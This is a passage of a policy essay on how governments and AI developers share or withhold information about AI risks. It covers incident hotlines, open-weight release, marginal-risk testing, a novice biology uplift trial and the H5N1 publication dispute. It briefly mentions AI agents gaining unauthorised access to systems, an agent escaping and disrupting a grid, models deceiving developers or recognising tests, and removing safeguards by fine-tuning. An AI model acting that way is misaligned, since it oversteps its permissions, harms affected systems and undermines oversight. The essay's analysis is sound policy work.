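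The experts VOA interviewed also had different thresholds in mind. Triolo suggested that an agent gaining unauthorised access to websites or other internet resources in either country could trigger a warning. Kyle Chan of the Brookings Institution expected the two sides to focus on serious physical or economic harm, such as an accidental cyberattack that shuts down a hospital. If an American agent did to a Chinese health portal what OpenAI's agent did to the Australian one, Washington would have to call Beijing under Triolo's threshold but probably not under Chan's.

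### Why states hold back

Companies hesitate to report failures because of lawsuits and competitors. Governments have additional reasons, including secrecy laws. If an American laboratory discovered from classified data that a model could help design a nuclear weapon, officials could tell a few close allies but not the whole network of institutes. The more dangerous a finding is, the fewer governments are likely to hear about it, so a repository of "non-sensitive findings" will make models look safer than they are.

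A warning can also reveal what a country's AI can do. If a government admits that its newest agent broke into a well-defended network, its rival learns that the agent can do this. Chris McGuire, a former National Security Council official, told a panel that the US leads in AI but that China is close enough to believe it can catch up, so each side has good reason to study the other's warnings for clues. A warning could reveal less if it left out the model and described only the victim's systems and how to secure them.

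Different legal definitions make this harder. As in the hospital example, European and American authorities require reports of different events, even though their governments are allies. Two governments could each follow their own law and still accuse each other of hiding something.

No government can fully verify that another has reported every incident, but it can roughly estimate the share reported. Suppose China reports 30 incidents to the US in a year. American investigators independently find ten incidents that Chinese models caused, and six of them are among the 30. This suggests that China reports about 60% of its incidents, so the true total would be about 50. Ecologists use the same method to count fish in a lake. The method fails if a government reports mainly the incidents it expects the other side to discover, because its reporting rate will then look much higher than it is.

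Nuclear accidents are easier for other countries to detect than AI incidents. In April 1986, instruments at a Swedish power station picked up radiation from Chernobyl before the Soviet Union had announced the accident. An AI model that deceives its developers inside a Chinese or American data centre produces no signal that other countries can measure.

### Why a hotline is easier to agree than a publication rule

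Governments can set up a hotline without changing their laws or controlling what their citizens publish, and officials decide each time whether to call. The United States and the Soviet Union set up theirs in 1963, within a year of the Cuban missile crisis. Governments adopted a convention on notifying each other of nuclear accidents only about five months after Chernobyl.

Calling can also benefit the caller, even if the other side never calls in return. Suppose an American company's agent escapes and disrupts a Chinese power grid. If the US stays silent, there is a 30% chance that China mistakes the disruption for a deliberate attack and retaliates, which would be a loss of 10 for the US. Calling causes embarrassment, a loss of 1, but reduces the chance of retaliation to 5%. The US's expected loss is 3 if it stays silent and 1.5 if it calls, so it should call.

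With these figures, calling is better than staying silent only if the chance of retaliation after silence is above 15%. Governments therefore have a reason to warn each other about incidents that the victim will notice and might misread, but much less reason to mention a near miss in their own laboratories. A hotline is mainly useful for avoiding conflict, and would do less to help other countries learn from failures.

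A rule against publishing dangerous research would have to bind thousands of people who don't work for a government. Officials would have to define in advance which results are dangerous, enforce the rule against their own scientists and trust other countries to do the same. US courts also rarely let the government block a publication in advance. The unilateralist's curse applies here too. If 20 countries each have an independent 95% chance of stopping a particular result from appearing, the chance that all of them succeed is only 36%. A single failure would make the result public, whereas a missed call on a hotline does not undo the earlier calls.

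Although a hotline is easy to agree on, either government can easily ignore it. In February 2023, after an American fighter shot down a Chinese balloon that had crossed the United States, the Pentagon asked for a call with China's defence minister, and Beijing refused. A channel run by technical staff might survive a political quarrel better than one between ministers, though Triolo thought its survival would depend on how well it protects sensitive information.

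### Could middle powers set the terms?

Gordon LaForge and Robert Orr propose that countries other than the US and China try to influence AI developers by setting conditions on access to their markets, in an article that PYMNTS's *Middle Powers Can Lead on AI Safety* (2026) summarises. India, Japan, South Korea, Brazil, South Africa and the EU's members would let companies sell AI models in their combined markets only if the companies accepted common safety requirements, including compulsory testing before release and independent audits. The governments would also share testing facilities and a system for monitoring and reporting incidents. LaForge and Orr want them to prepare a common agenda for the AI summit in Geneva in June 2027.

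Unlike the Paris Call, this would penalise developers that refused to report incidents, since they would lose customers. It would not need American consent. The EU has already shown on a smaller scale that companies will accept disclosure duties to keep access to a large market.

The plan's main weakness is that these countries depend on the models they would threaten to exclude. In June 2026 the Trump administration barred all non-Americans from using Anthropic's Fable 5 and Mythos 5, citing an unspecified national security concern, and Anthropic had to suspend access for every customer. Zach Meyers of the Brussels think tank CERRE said the episode showed how countries "can be put in an extremely vulnerable position" (Chan, 2026, *AI executives gather at G7 as Europeans seek checks on American dominance*). If the coalition shut out a leading model, its hospitals and banks could lose a tool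 for finding their security flaws while attackers elsewhere kept access to it. The US government could also retaliate, or offer early access to any country that left the coalition.

Members could respond by building their own models, and Canada announced a plan in June to help middle powers do so. They could also turn to open-weight models, but many of the best are Chinese, and exempting them from the requirements would defeat the purpose. It might be safer for the coalition to demand only incident reports and test summaries. Companies could comply cheaply, and the US government would find it harder to present the demand as an attack on American industry.

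The coalition would also need governments that care enough to risk a dispute. Antena 3's *Politico*, a Romanian summary of Politico's reporting, notes that EU leaders first discussed AI at a summit in Dublin in November 2026, four years after ChatGPT's launch, and soon moved on to who should represent the EU in peace talks between Russia and Ukraine. At the G7 in June, Dario Amodei and Demis Hassabis proposed a rival, American-led alliance to set AI rules, and Canada backed the idea, but the meeting produced nothing binding, according to Constantin (2026), in *Anthropic and Google DeepMind called for a US-led AI coalition*.

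The British prime minister, Andy Burnham, hopes to avoid choosing between these plans. enikos.gr's *«Συμμαχία των Προθύμων» για το AI*, citing Politico, reports that he wants the G20 to agree on a safety "pact" at its Manchester summit in November 2027. One senior figure familiar with the discussions described the approach as almost a coalition of the willing. But a G20 pact would need the consent of the US and China, and Burnham was expected to say little about it when he takes over the G20 presidency from Trump in Miami this month.

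## Why developers, academics and governments disagree

People disagree about facts, values and who has the right to decide AI information policy. A new study may change someone's mind about a fact, but it rarely settles disagreements about values or who should decide. For example, some states signed the Paris Call and others did not, although all of them could read the same public research on AI.

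| Disagreement about | Example | What could reduce it |
|---|---|---|
| Facts | Would a new open-weight model help an untrained person make a virus? | Experiments and records of misuse |
| Values | Is cheaper AI for poor countries worth a slightly higher risk of attack? | Argument and compromise |
| Authority | May a company decide alone to release something that could harm the public? | A law, or a procedure that people accept in advance |

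Whittlestone and Ovadya suspect that many apparent clashes of values are differences of belief. Two researchers may both care about openness and safety, but one expects criminals to misuse a result, while the other worries that secrecy will leave a few rich companies and countries in control of AI. They may also disagree about whether withholding results works, or about how AI will develop. A researcher who thinks much more dangerous models are coming soon has a reason to practise restraint on harmless ones, as Leahy did with GPT-2.

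This view is encouraging because people can test beliefs about risk. But the tests are slow and hard to interpret, and some people would oppose restrictions on research whatever the results.

### The case for each position

*Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* (Tse, Galeev and colleagues, 2026) makes a recent case for openness from China. It was written by Concordia AI, a social enterprise that works on AI safety, and Z.AI, the company behind the GLM models. The paper argues that outsiders need a model's weights to check its developer's claims properly and to do some kinds of safety research. Open weights also let a hospital run a model on its own computers and keep patients' records there, and let security teams adapt a model without depending on a foreign supplier. The paper adds that they spread the ability to build and govern AI "beyond a small set of incumbents". The argument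 may be sound even though Z.AI profits from it.

Academics have also made a case for openness. A University of Washington team built Grover, a model designed to write fake news, and published the code. According to Shevlane and Dafoe, the team believed that malicious people could easily build their own version and that defenders needed to study the attack. India's technology minister, Ashwini Vaishnaw, called "responsible openness of AI models" essential in his foreword to the *International AI Safety Report 2026*, by Bengio, Clare and colleagues.

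People who favour expert judgement think no general rule can anticipate every result, so someone who understands the details should weigh each one. Google said in 2019 that it generally shares its research but does not make it available "without first reviewing the potential risks for abuse". Whittlestone and Ovadya, who worked in academia and at a non-profit, likewise wanted norms and processes for weighing the risks of research against its benefits. American health officials relied on expert advice in the bird flu dispute of 2011–12.

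The case for public authority is that a release can harm people who never agreed to it and who can't vote out a company or an expert panel. Amodei's warning against relying on self-regulation shows that a developer can hold this view. Alex Pascal of Harvard and Governor Pritzker of Illinois have also called for regulation.

The United Nations' *Preliminary Report of the Independent International Scientific Panel on AI* (2026) finds that most countries lack the expertise to assess the most capable models and depend on systems "they cannot build, inspect, audit or fully adapt to local context". This dependence gives their governments a good reason to want a say, but their lack of expertise makes it harder for them to use it well.

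Governments' positions on AI also change after elections. Bommasani (2025), in *NeurIPS should lead scientific consensus on AI policy*, contrasts two American vice presidents. In 2023 Kamala Harris wanted to address "the full spectrum of AI risk", while in 2025 JD Vance told the Paris summit that he had come "to talk about AI opportunity". New evidence about models can explain little of that change.

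### How to measure what a release adds

The main factual dispute is about marginal risk, the risk that a release adds beyond that from information and tools already available. A chatbot that only repeats a chemistry textbook adds almost none. Bommasani notes that the first International AI Safety Report, in 2025, found broad agreement that people should judge open models by their marginal risk, though experts disagreed about its size. *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management* (2026) still calls it unclear how much risk open models will pose compared with closed ones.

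The advice in Tse and colleagues on estimating marginal risk before a release amounts to four steps:

1. Choose a possible harm and the people who might cause it, from ordinary users with ready-made tools to well-funded teams that could retrain the model.
2. Find out what those people can already do with existing tools and other models.
3. Strip the new model's safeguards and train it further for the harmful task, as a determined attacker would.
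4. Compare the results, and consider how well society could defend itself.

Developers need to remove the safeguards when they test a model, because attackers can often do so by training it a little more. One skilled team can then post the altered model online for people who couldn't have made the change themselves. Tse and colleagues admit that most evaluations still don't compare models systematically with what was already available.

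How much risk a new model seems to add depends heavily on what the tester compares it with. An open model slightly weaker than the best closed one seems to add nothing when compared with that model. But if the closed model's developer blocks dangerous requests and suspends the people who make them, an attacker's real alternative may be an older open model, and the new one could be a large improvement. Tse and colleagues recommend lighter checks for open models that are much weaker than the best closed models. That makes sense if attackers could easily replace the open model, but not if it is the best they can get.

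Small increases in risk can also accumulate. Suppose each new open model raises an attacker's chance of success by 10% relative to the model before it. No single release looks alarming, but after ten releases the chance is about 2.6 times the original. Developers could catch this by also comparing each model with those available on a fixed date, such as the start of 2025. Tse and colleagues ask developers to review the cumulative trend periodically, which would work too if someone acted on the result.

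Z.AI's release of GLM-5.3 shows how hard the judgement is. The company let vetted security partners test the model first, then offered wider access through its own service, and published the weights last. Even so, GLM-5.3 produced the Firefox attacks. Someone who thinks Z.AI released the model too early still has to show that attackers couldn't have done the same with another model.

### A trial with novices

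Many people worry most about biology, because a pandemic could kill millions. *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026) reports an unusually careful experiment on 153 people with little laboratory experience. They spent up to eight weeks in the summer of 2025 on tasks that stood in for making a virus. The researchers randomly assigned 76 of them to use the internet alone, and 77 to use the internet plus the leading models from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI, with the filters against misuse switched off. Nobody taught the participants how to do the tasks.

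Five people in the internet group and four in the AI group completed the core sequence of tasks. Almost everyone had expected more people to succeed and the AI group to do clearly better.

| Share completing the core sequence | Internet only | Internet and AI |
|---|---|---|
| Researchers' assumption when planning the trial | 18.8% | 40.4% |
| Average forecast by specialists and skilled forecasters | 12.0% | 27.0% |
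| Result | 6.6% | 5.2% |

Someone who favours openness can fairly point out that AI did not help these novices finish. Bengio and colleagues report that OpenAI's o3, one of the models the novices could use, had outperformed 94% of specialists at troubleshooting virology procedures. A high score on that kind of test evidently doesn't mean that a beginner will succeed in the lab. Participants in both groups found YouTube more helpful than any single model.

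But nine successes among 153 people are too few to show that AI makes no difference. The result is compatible with AI cutting the success rate by three-quarters or multiplying it by 2.6. Hong and colleagues calculate that if AI had doubled the odds of success, their trial would have had only a 36% chance of detecting it. A trial would need roughly 500 people to have an 80% chance of detecting an increase in the success rate from 6.6% to 13.2%.

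Someone who favours restriction can point to the rest of the data. For 21 of the 22 steps that the researchers tracked, more people in the AI group than in the comparison group completed the step. The AI group also grew cells successfully about six days sooner. When Hong and colleagues pooled the tasks, they estimated that AI makes success on a typical task about 1.4 times as likely, with a plausible range of 0.74 to 2.6. They chose this analysis after seeing how few people had succeeded, so it deserves less weight than the planned comparison.

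People would still disagree even if they knew the figure was exactly 1.4. A book on locks may be worth publishing even if it increases the number of people who can pick a lock by 40%, but there may be no benefit that justifies the same increase in the number who can make a dangerous virus.

The trial also tested models that are now old. Two newer models came out while it was running, and the results appeared six months after it ended. Anthropic's *System Card: Claude Fable 5 & Claude Mythos 5*, published in June 2026, states that Mythos 5 without safeguards "can significantly uplift well-resourced threat actors". Anthropic still judged that the model had not crossed its threshold for help with novel chemical or biological weapons.

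These findings are compatible because the trial measured what beginners did with mid-2025 models, while Anthropic was judging what a much newer model could do for people with money and skill. A randomised trial is stronger evidence than a company's assessment of its own product. But nobody appears to have published a comparable trial with a 2026 model, so people who must decide now have to rely on either the trial of older models or weaker evidence about newer ones.

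Better evidence is hard to get. Bengio and colleagues explain that researchers who test whether AI helps with real weapons may break national security laws or international treaties, and that much of what governments know is secret. Researchers therefore use harmless substitutes, and people can disagree about how well the results apply to real weapons. The debate over what to disclose thus depends partly on evidence that can't be made public.

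### Agreement on principles in 2023

Experts can agree on general practices and still have no rule for what to disclose. In April and May 2023, the Centre for the Governance of AI (GovAI) sent a survey to 92 specialists from leading AI laboratories, universities, civil society and elsewhere, and 51 replied. *Towards best practices in AGI safety and governance* (Schuett, Dreksler et al., 2023) reports that, on average, respondents agreed with each of the 50 statements about what the laboratories should do. The average score was 1.39 on a scale from −2 (strongly disagree) to 2 (strongly agree). The survey is now mainly useful as a record of how much experts agreed before lawmakers had settled any of the rules now in force.

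The researchers suspect that abstract wording raised the scores. For example, 98% agreed that laboratories should review the possible harms of research before publishing it. That agreement doesn't settle what a reviewer should do with a paper on how to remove a model's safeguards, whether its authors can appeal, or who else should hear about it. Conjecture, Google DeepMind and Navaie all favour some form of review, but their rules could produce three different decisions.

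A disclosure rule must specify what information goes to whom, and by when. Respondents gave less support to statements that came closer to specifying these details. Three of the five least popular proposals were to notify the government, affected parties or other laboratories before deploying a powerful model. Notifying other laboratories was the least popular, with an average score of 0.4. Respondents from laboratories gave notifying the government an average of 0.5, while academics gave it 1.5. With 25 respondents from laboratories and 13 from universities, this gap could be chance, but one would expect less support from laboratory staff because laboratories would have to do the notifying.

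The survey probably overestimated agreement too, because Schuett and colleagues mostly invited people who already worked on AI safety and governance. It is weak evidence about researchers who think the whole subject is exaggerated.

### The bird flu papers of 2011–12

Biologists had already had a dispute in which experts read the same papers and reached different conclusions. In 2011 two teams, led by Ron Fouchier in Rotterdam and Yoshihiro Kawaoka at the University of Wisconsin–Madison, made versions of the H5N1 bird flu virus that could spread between mammals through the air. H5N1 rarely infects people, but more than half of those with confirmed infections had died. Fouchier submitted his paper to *Science* and Kawaoka submitted his to *Nature*.

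The US government, which had helped fund the research, asked the National Science Advisory Board for Biosecurity for advice. In December 2011 the government announced the board's unanimous recommendation that the journals publish the general conclusions but leave out details that would let others repeat the work. The board could not stop publication. *Science* would cooperate only if the government had a plan to give the missing details to responsible scientists who needed them.

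No such system was ready in time. In February 2012 the World Health Organization held a meeting where the participants, mainly flu specialists, favoured publishing both papers in full after a delay. The American board met again at the end of March to consider revised versions. It voted unanimously to support publishing Kawaoka's paper, and by 12 votes to 6 to support publishing Fouchier's. Both had appeared by the end of June.

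Several things had changed between the two votes. The revised papers and further explanations suggested that the viruses were less dangerous than board members had feared. Officials gave the board a confidential briefing, and members heard that the findings could help countries watch for dangerous changes in wild viruses. Redaction also looked less practical, because export and freedom-of-information laws made it hard to share details with only some scientists. The government had also just issued a new policy for overseeing such research. With so many changes, it is hard to say which of them affected the votes.

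Michael Osterholm, an epidemiologist on the board, voted against publishing Fouchier's paper. In a letter that soon leaked, he complained that officials had designed the March meeting to produce the outcome it reached. He thought the board had heard a one-sided account of the risks and benefits, partly from people with an interest in the research. Outsiders can't easily judge his complaint because some of the evidence was secret, but it shows why people who lose a vote may not accept it as a fair test of the facts.

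The Dutch government also required Fouchier to get an export licence before he sent his revised paper to *Science*. He applied under protest, and the government granted the licence in April. An American advisory board, a UN agency, two journals and a Dutch ministry had all taken part in the decision, and nobody had settled in advance whose view would prevail if they disagreed.

AI developers can learn from the failed redaction that publishing part of a result requires a working way to share the rest. Officials had to start designing one when the papers were already awaiting publication. The comparison is weaker for model weights, because someone who reads a flu paper still has to do difficult laboratory work.

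### Acting without full agreement

Governments can start by asking scientists to set out what they know. Bengio and colleagues published such an account in February 2026, with help from more than 100 experts, including nominees from over 30 countries. They describe an "evidence dilemma", in which governments risk entrenching rules that don't work if they act early and risk serious harm if they wait for proof. A shared account at least stops each side from choosing its own studies. The UN's 40-member panel is attempting something similar and is due to publish its first full report in 2027 (United Nations, 2026).

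The main weakness of such reports is their lack of policy recommendations. Bengio and colleagues make none, and the UN panel describes its work as "policy-relevant but not policy-prescriptive". This helps governments with opposing policies to support the same report, but regulators still have to decide what level of risk is acceptable. The reports also go out of date quickly. According to the February edition, nobody had reported a general-purpose AI system carrying out a complete cyberattack in the real world, but by July OpenAI's agents had broken into Hugging Face.

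Bommasani wants scientists to go further and try to agree. He proposes that NeurIPS create a standing group on AI policy, invite papers that compare conflicting evidence, and hold debates with surveys of its members. His model is the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change, whose authors discuss disagreements at length instead of voting and use standard terms to show how sure they are. He suggests starting with technical questions, such as which tests of a model deserve trust. NeurIPS attracts researchers from every part of the field, so an agreement reached there would be hard to dismiss.

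Critics might object that a scientific conference should stay out of policy, or that AI researchers disagree too much. Bommasani replies that climate scientists once disagreed fiercely too. A more serious weakness is that seeking consensus favours moderate predictions that most people can accept. Some critics say the climate panel has played down extreme possibilities for this reason, and Bommasani acknowledges that AI experts disagree most about extreme risks. NeurIPS also depends heavily on money from AI companies, so a reassuring consensus would look suspicious.

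Thresholds fixed in advance let people agree on a rule before they know whose model it will stop. Tse and colleagues sort open-weight models into three zones. A developer can release a green model in full, but must restrict or stage the release of a yellow one and suspend the release of a red one. A company that accepts these rules early will find it harder to invent an excuse for releasing a valuable model that falls in the red zone. If several companies agree on the rules, they may have to consider antitrust law.

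A threshold still requires somebody to decide whether a model has crossed it. Tse and colleagues recommend a "holistic judgment" that combines the model's abilities, its likely users and society's defences, which brings back much of the argument the threshold was meant to avoid. A simple number avoids this but may measure the wrong thing. Several current laws use the amount of computing used in training, and Bommasani reports that researchers disagree about whether this is a good guide to risk. Tests of what a model can do measure risk more directly, but Bengio and colleagues warn that models increasingly recognise when someone is testing them.

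A delegated panel can handle cases that no threshold covers. Developers, scientists and officials agree on its members and promise to accept its decisions, even when they would have decided otherwise. The novice trial used such a panel, in which specialists in biosecurity, virology and national security weighed the risks of publishing the results and authorised publication. A majority vote also prevents the most or least cautious member from controlling the decision, as the earlier arithmetic showed.

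The weakest points of a panel are how its members are chosen and how the information they see is selected. The Frontier Model Forum helped to pay for the novice trial and had a representative on its advisory board. Nothing suggests that this affected the decision, but readers who distrust AI companies will notice the connection. Osterholm's complaint was about the choice of speakers. A panel for AI would be more credible if people with opposing views each appointed some members and could call their own witnesses.

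Restrictions that expire, like embargoes on disclosing software flaws, suit people who disagree about a risk but accept that they may soon learn more. The developer publishes on a set date unless somebody makes a case for waiting, so people who favour openness know when to expect publication and those who favour caution have time to prepare.

But nobody knows how long defenders will need, and the date may arrive before they are ready. If model weights are released too early, the release can't be undone. Allowing extensions reduces this danger but can turn a short delay into a long one. In January 2012 flu researchers announced a voluntary 60-day pause in experiments like Fouchier's and Kawaoka's, and it lasted about a year, partly because governments needed longer to write safety rules. A developer with a commercial reason to stay silent could ask for extensions indefinitely, so someone outside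 the company should have to approve each one.
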